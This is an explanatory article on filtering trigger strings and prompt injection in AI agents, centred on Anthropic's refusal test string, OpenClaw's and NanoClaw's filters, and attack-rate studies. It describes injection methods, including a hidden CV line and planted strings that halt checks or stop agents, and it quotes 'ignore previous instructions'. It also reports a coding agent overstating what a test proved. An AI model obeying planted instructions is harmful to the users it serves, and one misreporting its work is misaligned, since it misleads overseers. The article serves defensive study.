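# Filtering trigger strings from the input of a language model: what works and what fails in AI agents

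## How text reaches the model and where a filter can stand

An input filter is code that inspects text before a language model receives it and removes, replaces or blocks part of it. Developers build these filters into AI agents, which are programs that let a language model fetch web pages, open files and send messages as well as answer questions. An agent reads a lot of text that neither its developer nor its user wrote, and some of that text can make it misbehave. Sometimes the cause is a trigger string, an exact sequence of characters that makes a model or the system serving it behave in a set way. For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, documented a trigger string so that developers could make Claude refuse on demand. Sometimes the cause is a copy of the markers that tell a model who said what in a conversation. Very often it is an ordinary sentence, such as a request to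 forward somebody's email. A filter that reliably catches a fixed string may be nearly useless against an ordinary sentence, and no filter helps against text that never passes through it.

### One task, call by call

The language model in an agent takes in text and produces text, and one round of this is an inference call. If a user tells the agent to summarise a web page and email the result to a colleague, the model cannot open the page or send the email itself. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps of an inference call for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software splits the incoming text into tokens, which are often pieces of words, and replaces each with a number from the model's vocabulary. The model produces new tokens one at a time, and software turns them back into text. All the text that goes into the call is the context. The context window is the limit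 on its size, and the reply counts towards that limit too.

The harness, which is the program around the model, does the rest. It assembles the context, runs the tools and stores the history. If the model's reply is a request to use a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the output (the tool result) to the conversation and calls the model again. It goes round this agent loop until a reply comes back with no tool request in it. The web page job takes three calls if all goes well:

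| Call | New text in the context | Who wrote the new text | The model's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standing instructions, descriptions of the tools, the user's request | The developer and the user, plus the maker of any tool from outside | A request to fetch the page |
| 2 | The model's first reply and the page | The model and **a stranger** | A request to send an email with the summary |
| 3 | The model's second reply and the mail tool's report | The model and the mail service, possibly quoting **a stranger** | A message telling the user that the job is done |

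Each call includes the earlier text along with the new text. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the same loop for Claude, where each follow-up request contains the original messages, the model's reply and the tool result. So the model receives the page at call 2 and again at call 3. If the user then asks the agent to send the summary to a second colleague, the model receives the page once more. A harness that removes a trigger string from the page after call 2 protects the later calls but not call 2 itself.

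When a conversation's history grows too long for the context window, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. In an early version of Codex, the replacement was a plain-text summary. Bolin explains that it now includes an encrypted item that the harness cannot read, so the harness cannot search that item for anything that remains of the stranger's page.

Text can also reach the model by less obvious routes than the page. Tool descriptions can come from outside servers, which can change their list of tools mid-conversation. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* tells developers to return a tool's error in the same slot as a normal result, so if a mail server rejects a message, the server's wording can end up in the context. *Trusted Message History*, from the documentation for the agent-building toolkit Strands Agents, covers stored conversations. Outsiders who can write to an application's stored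 history can add forged tool results, and removing one dangerous part does not make the rest safe. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2025) adds two more routes, the agent's long-term memory and messages from other agents.

Restricting who can message an agent does not close these routes. According to its documentation, OpenClaw, an agent that people message much as they would a contact, still takes in search results, emails, attachments and pasted logs even if only its owner can message it.

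### Where a filter can stand, and what it can do there

A developer can filter the user's message as it arrives, each tool result as it comes back, or the whole context just before it is sent to the model. API role labels do not always distinguish user messages from tool results. Anthropic's examples for Claude put a tool result inside a message whose role is "user", so a page written by an unknown author has the same role as the text the user typed.

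In OpenAI's toolkit for agents, input guardrails (automatic checks on what comes in) run only for the first agent in a chain, according to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*. The toolkit's own guide adds that they check only the initial user input. In the web page job, such a check would inspect the request to summarise the page but not the page itself. A developer who wants the page checked has to attach a separate guardrail to the tool that fetches it. By default, an input guardrail also runs alongside the model call instead of before it. It can stop a run that has started, but the model may already have the text by then.

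Developers cannot filter the results of some tools before the model reads them. Anthropic, for example, offers versions of web search and web fetch that run on its own servers. According to Anthropic, when the model calls only such tools, the results normally go straight back to the model, and the developer's code receives them afterwards with the answer. Only Anthropic can screen these results before the model reads them.

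When a filter finds something, it can remove the string and pass on the rest, replace the string with a harmless placeholder, block the whole text, or flag it for a person. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends removal as one layer among several. It says application code should take out unnecessary Unicode characters and phrases that tell the model to ignore its instructions. Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* leans towards blocking, with the developer first sending each tool result to a small, cheap model. If that model reports a suspected injection, the main model gets an error or a stripped summary instead of the page, and the developer considers telling the user. OpenAI's toolkit can also pause a run until a person approves a sensitive step, such as sending the email in the example. Because this approval step checks the agent's actions, it works even when the filter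 on incoming text has missed something.

A filter that checks only the user's message would miss the kind of attack that succeeded more often in OpenAI's tests of its model GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures, in which about 0.05% of direct attacks through chat succeeded, against an average of 3.77% for attacks hidden in content that agents process. These were separate tests, so the exact ratio means little, but the results run against AWS's description of user input as the primary attack vector for agents.

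### Why the model does not simply ignore the page's orders

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that an agent reads, so that the agent serves the attacker instead of the user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview. He needs no access to the recruiter's system, and the recruiter may not notice the line, since hidden text can be white on a white background. Anthropic gives an example of such text in an email that an agent reads on its user's behalf.

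The model receives the CV and the recruiter's words in one run of tokens, though it should take orders only from the recruiter. Developers mark the parts with labels for the system's instructions, the user, the tools and so on, and companies train their models to give the labels different weight. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how closely a model's internal representation of text follows these labels. They trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal activity which label a piece of text carried, using identical text under every label so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. They then ran the classifiers on a short conversation about gardening with the open model gpt-oss-20b. Passages of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning at 85% with the proper labels and 83% with every label removed,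 so the result depended almost entirely on the style of the text. The same measure also tracked real failures. Over 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the model confused the roles least to 70% where it confused them most.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention of attacks is impossible in any model that represents instructions and data in one shared space without enforcing a separation between them. The proof rules out a guarantee only for models of that design. It does not establish how often attacks succeed in practice or what a harness can prevent from outside the model.

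SQL injection is an earlier example of a similar problem. Programs send commands to databases in a language called SQL. A careless website pastes the text from its search box straight into such a command, so a visitor who types a fragment of a command can get the database to run it. For years this was among the most damaging flaws on the web. It was cured by the parameterised query, not by better recognition of malicious input. In a parameterised query, the program fixes the command first, with a blank in it, and sends the visitor's text separately as a value for the blank. The database can then treat that text only as a value.

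Prompt injection resembles SQL injection but can't be fixed the same way. Parameterised queries work because SQL has a grammar that lets a parser tell commands from values. Natural language has no such grammar, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), and a model follows instructions wherever they appear in the text. David C thinks the comparison is dangerous because it leads web developers to expect a similar fix. He recommends that they treat the model as "inherently confusable" and limit the damage it can do.

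Sources disagree somewhat about how much careful packaging helps. Anthropic advises developers to wrap outside text in JSON, a strict data format, because its escaping rules make it unambiguous where the text begins and ends. This holds for a program that parses JSON, but a language model does not parse the text in that sense. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) classes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful practice that creates no hard security boundary. Anthropic also trains Claude to be sceptical of instructions inside tool results, so for Claude the packaging probably does lower the odds of an attack working, but it cannot strictly separate data from instructions as a parameterised query does.

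### Closed or open, and the same text or another

If the model does not reliably distinguish instructions from data, a filter has to catch dangerous text before it reaches the model. Whether the filter can do this depends on two things.

A set of dangerous strings is closed if somebody can write down every member, and open otherwise. Anthropic's refusal test string is a single known string, so it forms a closed set. So do the reserved tokens of any given model, which its designers set aside for structure such as the start of a system message. Orders in ordinary language form an open set, and David C warns developers against lists of forbidden phrases because there are infinitely many ways to rephrase an attack. A list can cover a closed set completely, but it covers only the phrases its author thought of when the set is open.

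The other is whether the filter inspects the same text that the model receives or, where the provider's code looks for a string, the same text that this code checks. If the two differ, even a complete list of strings can still fail. The developer does not write the final prompt. Codex sends OpenAI a structured list of items, some of them encrypted, and the server arranges them into the model's input, as Bolin describes. Results from tools that run on the provider's servers reach the model without passing through the harness. An agent that controls a browser may take in a page as a screenshot, which a text search cannot read. The AWS advice to normalise text first, by converting variant forms of the same characters to one standard form, addresses a small part of this problem. Filtering late, on the fully assembled context, addresses more of it, but the last step still happens on a machine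 the developer does not control.

### Measuring a filter

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attacker achieves their goal. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times (about 3.2%). Across models, the rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

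The measured benefit of a filter can depend heavily on whether one counts tries or scenarios. In September 2026 Anthropic published tests of Claude Fable 5.1 in which an automated attacker had 200 tries at each of 40 coding scenarios. It succeeded in 56.87% of its tries, and at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios. When Anthropic added a check that inspects tool results before the model acts on them, the share of successful tries fell to 12.80%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 scenarios. The scenario count matters more to a defender whose opponent can keep trying. The attacker had an advantage in this test because it had trained on the same 40 scenarios. Without the check, all its successes came through Claude Opus 4.8, an older model to which Anthropic's safety system passes some requests.

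In other scenarios, single attempts from a fixed collection of known attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 only 0.1% of the time. Much of the gap between 0.1% and 56.87% arises because an adaptive attacker knows the defence and adjusts the attack to it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks. Most of them failed more than 90% of the time, although the majority had originally been reported to have attack success rates close to zero. A low success rate on a fixed list of attacks is good evidence only that a filter stops the attacks on that list.

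Filters also produce false positives, meaning they treat harmless text as dangerous. AWS recommends that developers set thresholds for false positives and retest whenever the system changes. David C's post, a government warning about prompt injection, is a useful test case because it quotes "ignore previous instructions" to explain the attack. An agent whose filter deletes that phrase would give its user a garbled account of the post.

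## Claude's refusal test string, 2025 to 2026

In early 2026, anyone who could get an agent running on Claude to read Anthropic's refusal test string could stop that agent. The string should be as easy to filter as any. It is a readable label that includes the words "trigger refusal", followed by 64 random-looking letters and digits, so nobody types it by accident. Yet the problem ended for everyone only when Anthropic disabled the string.

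### A tool for testing

Developers' programs send text to Claude and receive its replies through an API. A reply can stream, arriving a few words at a time. Anthropic runs classifiers (automatic checks for content that breaks its policies) during streaming, and since the Claude 4 models a classifier can end a reply before it is complete. The API then gives "refusal" as the stop reason, the field that records why a reply ended. In its September 2025 documentation, Anthropic warned developers that a refusal came with no further message. A program might receive only the word "Hello", so its developer had to write a suitable message for the user.

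Developers needed to test refusals without writing a prompt that broke the rules, so Anthropic printed the test string in the same documentation for them to send as their prompt. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, explains that the string let developers reliably check how a program handled partial text and a missing message.

Anthropic documented a second string for a different feature, the encryption of reasoning. AWS's *Thinking encryption* explains that safety systems sometimes flagged part of the written reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, and the API then returned that part encrypted. Programs had to pass the encrypted block back unchanged. The code editor Zed had a bug in its handling of these blocks, which appeared too rarely for the developers to reproduce easily. With the second string, they could trigger it constantly, according to their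 notes on the fix, *agent: Fix issue with Anthropic thinking models*.

### The string gets out

The refusal string also worked when it appeared in a web page or file that Claude read, and news of this spread in January 2026. Lizzie Moratti, who posts as morattisec, reported that giving Claude a link to the string's own documentation page and asking "what is this?" was apparently enough to stop it. Moratti expected that people might hide the string in malware to prevent analysis, and Frichette's article later listed a case of malware that used it.

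Others wanted to keep Claude away from their own work. The blogger Aphyr put the string on every page of the blog after receiving so much spam written by language models. Aphyr then asked Claude about one of those pages and got a notice that safety filters had flagged the chat. In February, *of agents and refusals* (cerement, 2026) passed on advice to put the string in CLAUDE.md, a file of project instructions for Anthropic's coding agent. Cerement doubted that this was worth it, because other programmers take the file's presence as a sign that AI wrote the code.

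In Aphyr's tests, the string stopped Claude only when it was formatted as code, and Claude ignored it in a page's headers and ordinary paragraphs. Aphyr offers no reason, but one plausible explanation is that the software that converts web pages to plain text for Claude dropped or altered the string everywhere else, since such software tends to copy code exactly. If so, the text that Anthropic's systems checked differed from the raw page, and a filter that searched only the raw page would have searched the wrong text. Aphyr also noticed that Claude often read a stored copy of a page instead of fetching it again, so the string could take days to have any effect.

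The second string was even less reliable. Frichette tried it on several models and found that it often did nothing. Supermodel Tools' *test_redacted_thinking()* reproduces a test from LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, in which a programmer commented that the string might be broken on Claude Sonnet 4.5. There may be a simpler explanation. According to the AWS page, Claude 4 models do not produce the encrypted blocks that the string was meant to test. Adding the second string to a filter therefore probably made no difference on newer models.

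### One page, many failed calls

Suppose the page in the summarise-and-email job contains the refusal string. The first call works normally, because Claude has not yet received the page. The second call includes the page and ends in a refusal, perhaps before Claude has written anything, and no email goes out.

By now the page is in the stored history. If the user types "try again" or asks about something unrelated, the harness sends the whole conversation, including the page, and gets another refusal. Anthropic told developers to expect this and to remove or rewrite the refused turn before continuing. Frichette calls such a refusal "sticky" because one planted string can block every later request until somebody cleans the history.

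Removing the string from an agent's context is fiddly. The string sits in a tool result, which the user may never have seen, so a harness that discards only the user's latest message leaves it in place. Clearing the whole history removes the string but also discards the agent's other work, and the agent will stop again if its next task takes it back to the same page. In *The Refusal String Attack* (clawtom, 2026), an agent built on Claude reports that after someone left a string on its Wikipedia talk page, it took twelve hours of debugging to find the cause, and the repair included clearing a context that earlier runs had already poisoned.

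### A failure that counts as a success

Web services report the outcome of each request with a number, where 200 means success and numbers in the 400s and 500s mean errors. Operators commonly set an alarm for when the share of errors rises. The API returns a refusal with the number 200 because the service processed the request successfully and stopped the reply on purpose. An agent can therefore fail at every task while its error rate stays at zero. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, in a version from November 2026, warns about this and advises developers to count refusals separately. When developers submit requests in a batch, a refused request comes back with the status "succeeded".

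The agent loop can fail in the same way. A simple harness treats any reply without a tool request as the final answer. A short code example in Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* does this, so it would treat a refusal as the finished result. Elsewhere on the same page, though, Anthropic advises always checking the stop reason.

A run stopped by the string is a nuisance when the agent is summarizing a web page, but it matters more when the agent is checking something. Olejnik's *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches* describes an automated assessment of documents or source code in which the string sits in a comment or a footer. The run ends before anything is checked, and the record can look like a normal completion, so whoever wrote the document has in effect exempted it from inspection. Olejnik recommends that the program mark the document "assessment incomplete"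 and retry without a language model.

Anthropic has since made refusals more informative. By April 2026, its Ruby code library had fields for a policy category and an explanation, according to RubyDoc.info. However, a copy of Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* from 13 May still had the warning that no message would come. In June, after criticism of safeguards that had downgraded some requests to Claude Fable 5 without telling users, Anthropic said every flagged API request would return a reason, according to Fortune (2026).

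A refusal can now come with a category, such as "cyber" or "bio", and a sentence of explanation. This would have shortened the search for a developer whose agent had stopped responding. However, Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that both fields are empty when a refusal fits no named category. A separate Anthropic guide advises developers to base their program's logic on the stop reason and treat the details as extra information. But in Managed Agents, another Anthropic product, a refused turn can carry the stop reason for a normal ending, so the developer has to check both the stop reason and the details. At least in Anthropic's examples, neither the category nor the explanation identifies the passage that caused the refusal, so if an agent has read twenty pages, somebody still has to work out which one was responsible.

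### What developers could do about it

Frichette thought the risk arose when developers put text from outsiders into the context without safeguards, and he did not regard the string as a flaw in Claude itself. He listed four consequences. An attacker could halt any process that needs Claude's output to finish, such as code review or the sorting of support tickets. If the application stored and replayed its conversations, a single string could cause a lasting outage. A customer of a shared service could plant the string in their own sessions to escape an automated compliance check. Because the string worked only on Claude, an attacker could also use it to find out which company's model an application was running, which helps in planning other attacks.

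He recommends five measures, and each leaves a gap:

| Measure | What it achieves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Filter the string out of user input, retrieved documents and tool results | Claude never receives the string | Text that bypasses the developer's code, and copies already in the history |
| Detect each refusal, then reset or prune the context | Later calls work again | The refused call has failed, and the agent may read the same page again |
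| Keep little history and avoid replaying whole conversations | The string drops out sooner | The first call still fails |
| Fall back to stored content, a fixed rule or a person | The user gets some kind of answer | An attacker can still force the fallback |
| Raise an alarm when refusals spike, and quarantine sessions that keep refusing | Somebody finds out | The alarm comes after the damage |

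Filtering is the only measure that prevents the first refusal, and agent developers turned to it. According to a conversation log on Traces, OpenClaw had code that removed the string from the user's message. clawtom submitted a filter for the NanoClaw harness that replaces the string in web tool results. Agents still need the other measures, because a filter does nothing about a string that has already got through.

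### The antivirus precedent

Claude's refusal test string resembles a harmless 68-character file that antivirus researchers created in the early 1990s for EICAR, a European antivirus institute. Most antivirus products react to the file as if it were a virus, so customers can check that the software is running without handling a real one. According to AMTSO's *The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (2016), the researchers wanted a helpdesk worker to be able to read the characters out over the telephone.

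The refusal string worked on the same principle, but clawtom points out that people run the EICAR file on their own machines to test their own scanner, while a stranger leaves the refusal string where somebody else's agent will find it. EICAR's *Download Anti Malware Testfile* explains that antivirus products typically report the test file under an obvious name such as "EICAR-AV-Test". But a developer whose agent had read the refusal string got only the same "refusal" that a real violation would have produced.

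EICAR's test string was also misused. Under the original definition, antivirus products were supposed to react to any file that started with the string's 68 characters, whatever followed. One worm's author put the characters at the start of its code, and many products identified the worm as the harmless test file. Some products also flagged files that contained the string somewhere in the middle. In 2003 EICAR and the antivirus companies tightened the definition so that the string must come first, only blank characters may follow it, and the whole file may not exceed 128 characters. An article that quotes the string should therefore cause no alarm.

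Anthropic could have set a similar rule, so that the refusal string worked only as the whole of a user's message. Its documentation told developers to send the string as their prompt, but the string also worked when it was buried in a web page. Under the rule, developers could have kept their test, and a planted copy would have had no effect. Anthropic would have had to check more than the role label, because tool results carry the same label as the user's own messages.

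### Anthropic disables the string

A reader of Aphyr's blog predicted that Anthropic would take the string out of its documentation within about two days, but it seems to have taken longer. Clawtom was still describing the string as a live threat on 9 March 2026. By 13 May the documentation no longer contained it, and Frichette added a notice to his article that Anthropic had patched the behaviour as of May. The November version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* does not contain the string either. Frichette's notice does not specify whether Anthropic removed the trigger altogether or only restricted where it works.

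Deleting the string from the documentation would have achieved little by itself, because copies were already all over the web. Disabling the trigger did several things that no customer's filter could. It protected every customer, including those who had never heard of the string. It covered the results of web searches run on Anthropic's servers, which customers cannot screen. It should also have freed any stuck conversation, because a string left in the history became ordinary text and nobody had to find and delete it. It also left the text Claude reads unchanged, whereas a filter would remove the string from Frichette's article.

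The customer's filter had one advantage, which was speed. A developer could install one in January and did not have to wait for Anthropic.

Disabling the string also meant that Aphyr and others could no longer use it to turn Claude away, and developers lost a dependable way to test how their programs handle refusals. The November documentation lists no replacement. Developers can still fake a refusal in test code, but the fake is based on their own idea of a refusal, which may differ from a real one in ways the program needs to handle.

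The classifiers still cause refusals. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) and the security news site WeLiveSecurity report that malware writers now put text on forbidden subjects into their code, apparently to make AI scanners refuse to read on. Olejnik considers such triggers less predictable than the fixed string because they depend on policy and context. No complete list of them exists, so they are also much harder to filter. Detecting refusals and cleaning the history therefore still matter. Anthropic charges for refusals in some categories, including "bio", even when Claude has produced no output, so an agent that keeps resending such a text may be charged for every failed call.

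## OpenClaw: a filter on the user's message only

On 21 January 2026, while Anthropic's refusal test string still worked, the open-source agent OpenClaw gained a filter for it. The filter searched only the message that started a task. OpenClaw also sent Claude web pages, files and old conversations, and a copy of the string in any of those could still stop the agent.

People run OpenClaw on their own computers and write to it through apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. They use it to check inboxes, coordinate calendars and run coding agents, according to OpenClaw. In January, when it was still called Clawdbot, the project was already very popular. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates OpenClaw's code repository to 24 November 2025 and counted 117,532 stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark) by 30 January.

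### The change of 21 January

A conversation log on Traces reproduces the code. In it, a programmer asked a coding agent what an odd line in Clawdbot's source was for. The agent traced the line to a change by Peter Steinberger, Clawdbot's developer, titled "fix: guard anthropic refusal trigger". According to a comment in the code, the purpose was to stop the string from "poisoning session transcripts" (the stored conversations).

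The filter is a few lines long. It first checks which provider's model will answer the incoming message. If the provider is "anthropic", it searches the message for the readable label at the start of the refusal string and replaces every copy with the same words separated by spaces instead of underscores, plus "(redacted)". Messages to other providers go through unchanged.

The code ignores the 64 characters that follow the label. This is reasonable because breaking the label breaks the whole string, so the remaining characters should have no effect. The filter would also have caught a new string if Anthropic had kept the label and changed the ending. However, it also alters harmless messages. If a user asks Clawdbot what the label means, the filter rewrites the label in the question, although Claude can still read it.

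Filtering the user's message was worth doing because someone other than the agent's owner could deliberately paste the trigger string into a shared Slack or Discord channel.

However, the provider check can let the string reach Claude when a user switches models partway through a conversation, which OpenClaw allows. If a user pastes the string while an OpenAI model is answering, the filter skips the message, the string has no effect on that model, and the harness stores it. If the user then switches to Claude, the harness sends the string with the history and Claude refuses. This follows from the code, although the log records no such case. OpenClaw can also reach Claude through other companies' services, such as Amazon Bedrock. If the code uses a different provider name for those services, as seems likely, the filter did not run on messages sent through them.

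### The other ways into the context

The filter runs before the agent loop starts, so it doesn't check tool results, which bring in most of the outside text. According to CodeDocs Vault, a set of notes on the code, OpenClaw hands the prompt to a separate software toolkit in one step and then waits for the agent to finish, which may take ten or more tool calls.

| Channel | How a stranger's text gets in | Did the January filter touch it? |
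|---|---|---|
| Current message | Somebody writes or pastes it | **Yes**, if the provider was "anthropic" |
| Stored history | The harness resends earlier messages and tool results | No |
| Tool results | The agent opens a page, file or email | No |
| Memory and instruction files | Somebody, or the agent itself, copies outside text into them | No |
| Messages from other agents | Another agent passes on something it has read | Probably, if the message started a run; not if it came back as a tool result |
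| Logs | A stranger's request leaves text in a log that the agent later reads | Only if a person pasted the log into a message |

Tool results were the most exposed channel. The copy of the trigger string that stopped clawtom was on a web page that a scheduled job fetched. clawtom used a different harness, but OpenClaw's filter would not have helped, because it would have searched only the instruction to fetch the page, not the page itself.

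Stored history made this worse. The harness probably saved the user's messages after filtering them, so the string did not enter the history through those messages. But the filter did not remove the string from a page already in the history, and the January change did not add the clean-up that Anthropic advised after a refusal. The filter would search only the user's next message, which would then go to the model together with the page.

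Shortening the history might not have helped either. *Pi Agent Runtime*, another set of notes on OpenClaw's code, describes how the harness asks a model to summarise a conversation that has grown too long. The January code filtered only the incoming prompt, so a summarising call would also have received the string. If Claude was writing the summary, it would probably have refused.

Memory files and instruction files reach the model by another route. According to the same notes, the harness builds files such as SOUL.md, which holds standing instructions for the agent, into the system prompt, and adds material from memory through separate code. A string in one of these files could cause more trouble than one on a web page, because it would come back in new conversations and clearing the history would not remove it.

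Messages between agents are harder to classify. One OpenClaw agent can send a prompt to another, and according to *Pi Agent Runtime*, sub-agents go through the same function that contains the filter. So the filter probably did search a message from another agent if that message started a run, even though it was meant for users' messages. OpenClaw's *Transcript hygiene*, which documents how the harness prepares stored conversations for the model, describes a label that marks such a message as not from the user. The label may help the model decide how far to trust the message, but it would not have changed the refusal string's effect.

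Logs are the least obvious channel, because the person who writes the text doesn't need access to the agent. GitLab's *GHSA-g27f-9qjv-22pm* (2026), a security advisory of 17 February, describes a flaw in OpenClaw's gateway, the program that accepts connections from outside. If a connection closed before it was complete, the gateway logged some of what the visitor had sent, without cleaning it or limiting its length. Anyone who could reach the gateway could therefore add text of their choice to the log without signing in. The text had no effect until someone asked an AI to read the log, perhaps to find out why connections were failing.

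The advisory concerns planted instructions in general, but the refusal string could have reached the agent through a log in the same way. The filter would have searched the log if the owner had pasted it into a message, but not if the owner had asked the agent to open the log file, because the text would then have arrived as a tool result.

GitLab rates the flaw as low severity, and OpenClaw fixed it in version 2026.2.13. The fix applies where the stranger's text enters the log. An agent that helps with debugging will also read logs from other programs, which can contain strangers' text.

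### Did later versions filter more?

There is little sign that the filter was extended beyond the user's message. *Pi Agent Runtime* describes the code as of April 2026, when the file containing the filter had grown to 1,159 lines. The notes still mark only the user's message as "scrubbed for Anthropic magic strings", and the harness still loads the history separately.

OpenClaw's documentation supports this. By November 2026, *Transcript hygiene* listed many changes that the harness makes to a conversation before sending it. The harness shrinks large images, drops malformed tool calls, matches tool results to the calls that produced them and removes some empty messages. Removing the refusal string is not on the list. The page also states that the harness does not mask secrets such as passwords in tool results or conversation text, so the model receives them unchanged. In July, OpenClaw described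 a repair pass that could rewrite conversations on disk, but only to fix malformed lines and invalid turns.

Documentation can leave things out, so someone may have widened the filter without documenting it. There was little reason to do so after Anthropic disabled the string in May. The relevant period is the four months or so before that, and for at least part of it OpenClaw's filter seems to have covered only the incoming prompt.

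### A test that may pass without the filter

Steinberger's change also added 78 lines to a live test, which sends messages to real models and checks the replies. The test builds a token from the label, an underscore and 32 new random characters on each run, then sends it to the model and asks for the single word "ok" in reply. If the reply contains "ok", the test sends a second message in the same conversation, asking for "still ok". The second message is a good check because the refusal string caused most of its harm by blocking later messages.

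The test never sends the refusal string, because its token has the right label but the wrong ending. If Anthropic's systems reacted only to the complete string, Claude would have answered "ok" even without the filter, and the test would still have passed. This is an inference from the code, not the result of running the test with the filter removed.

The log contains some evidence for it. The programmer pasted the label on its own into the conversation, and the coding agent replied normally. By then the agent had also read the label many times in the results of its own code searches and had carried on working. The agent nevertheless told the programmer that "The test passing proves the scrubbing works." Immediately afterwards it pointed out that it had just responded normally to the label. This undercuts its conclusion, because if the label is harmless by itself, passing the test is no evidence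 that the filter works. The log does not include the model's name, though the model's remarks suggest that it was Claude.

Steinberger may have had a good reason to leave the real string out. If the test file had contained it, any Claude-based coding agent that opened the file would have stopped, including one trying to fix the test. The test could avoid this by storing the string in pieces and joining them when it runs.

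A sound live test would need a control. The developer would first send the complete string with the filter off and confirm that Claude refuses, then send the same message with the filter on and check for a normal answer. Without the first step, a normal answer could mean that the filter works, that the test string is wrong or that Anthropic has changed something. Since May the control would fail because the real string no longer causes a refusal, so the developer would know that the test can no longer show whether the filter works.

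The test would also have to cover the other channels. OpenClaw's *Live model smoke (profile keys)*, which documents the same test file, describes a test that writes a random value into a file, prompts the agent to read the file and checks that the agent returns the value. If the file had also contained the refusal string, this test would have shown that the filter missed tool results. As of September 2026, the documentation lists checks for reading files, running commands and recognising images, but none for refusals.

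A simpler test doesn't need a model. The developer replaces the connection to Anthropic with code that records the outgoing request, puts the string in each channel in turn, and searches the recorded request for it. The test is free, so it can run after every code change, whereas OpenClaw's live tests run on demand and use real accounts with the model companies. It would also still work now that Anthropic has disabled the string. It can't show whether the string makes Claude refuse, but that depends on Anthropic's systems, not on the filter.

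### Filtering each channel or the whole context

Steinberger could have extended OpenClaw's filter by adding the same search to every channel or by searching the whole context just before each call to the model.

Filtering each channel lets the harness check every piece of text once, on arrival, and store the clean version. Because the source of the text is known at that point, the harness can block a stranger's web page but leave the owner's message alone. It can also record which page contained the string, which was not clear from Anthropic's refusal. The drawback is that developers have to find every channel, and each new tool or messaging app may add another. If they miss one, the gap has no visible effect until the string arrives through it. Text stored before the filter existed also remains unfiltered.

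A search of the assembled context covers everything the harness sends in readable form, whatever its source. It has to run inside the agent loop before every call, rather than once at the start as OpenClaw's filter did. *Pi Agent Runtime* puts the history at 40,000 to 150,000 tokens per call, and an ordinary computer can search that much text for a fixed string almost instantly. But if the filter were itself a language model, it would have to read 1.5 million tokens over ten calls with 150,000 tokens of history each, and most of that text would be repeated.

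Rewriting the context at that point can also damage the agent's work. For example, a Claude agent might be editing a file in OpenClaw's source code that contains both the label and its harmless replacement. A filter on the whole context would make the two look the same, and the agent would break the filter if it copied the altered line back into the file. Filtering every tool result has the same drawback, but that filter can more easily exempt the owner's own files.

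Changing old messages can also cause errors on recent models. Claude returns its written reasoning with a signature, a code that lets Anthropic check that nobody has altered the reasoning. According to *Transcript hygiene*, on newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2 the signature also depends on the conversation before the reasoning. If the harness changes that conversation and sends the old signature, Anthropic can reject the request. OpenClaw already has this problem when it replaces a long history with a summary. It removes the old signatures, and the model then loses that reasoning. The Claude 4 models in use in January did not have this restriction. Changing earlier text can also make a call cost more, because model companies charge less for the start of a context when it matches the start of an earlier one.

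The filter avoids both problems if it makes the same replacement on every call from the beginning of the conversation. Claude then receives only the clean version, and the earlier text doesn't change between calls. The problems arise when a developer installs the filter, or adds a string to its list, during a conversation. The filter also must not change the signed reasoning.

For a fixed string, it is probably best to clean each channel's input as it arrives, then search the whole context without changing it before calling the model. If the search finds the string, the harness can hold back the call and report which message contains it. The developer then gets a clear error instead of a refusal that looks like a success, and learns which channel the first filter missed.

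## NanoClaw: a filter on what web tools return

In March 2026 an AI agent called Tom proposed a filter for tool results, which OpenClaw's filter had missed. Tom is built on Claude and runs on the open-source harness NanoClaw, and the refusal test string had already stopped it once. The first version of the filter did not change what the model received, and the corrected version probably did not either.

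### Two attempts on a talk page

In the first week of March, Tom began editing Wikipedia as TomWikiAssist, mainly on AI safety and long-term forecasting. *TomWikiAssist*, a post on the blog The Wikipedian, recounts how volunteers recognised the writing as AI-generated and flagged it on 6 March. Tom replied that it was an AI agent. Wikipedia forbids using AI to write new articles from scratch, so an editor posted the refusal string, with the comment "well, it's time to test the claude killswitch", on the account's talk page, where editors leave each other messages.

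It worked. Tom had a scheduled job that fetched the talk page, and the session died every time. Writing as clawtom, Tom describes having little to go on, since a session that dies on the string looks the same from outside as one that hits a time limit or a bug. The first clue was a set of usage policy violations in the logs, which suggested that the agent was doing something it shouldn't. Tom and its operator therefore removed Wikipedia from the agent's goals, but the sessions kept dying, presumably because the page was still in the stored context. Finding the string took twelve hours. The operator then changed the main session's code to replace the string before the text entered the context, and cleared the scheduled job's history.

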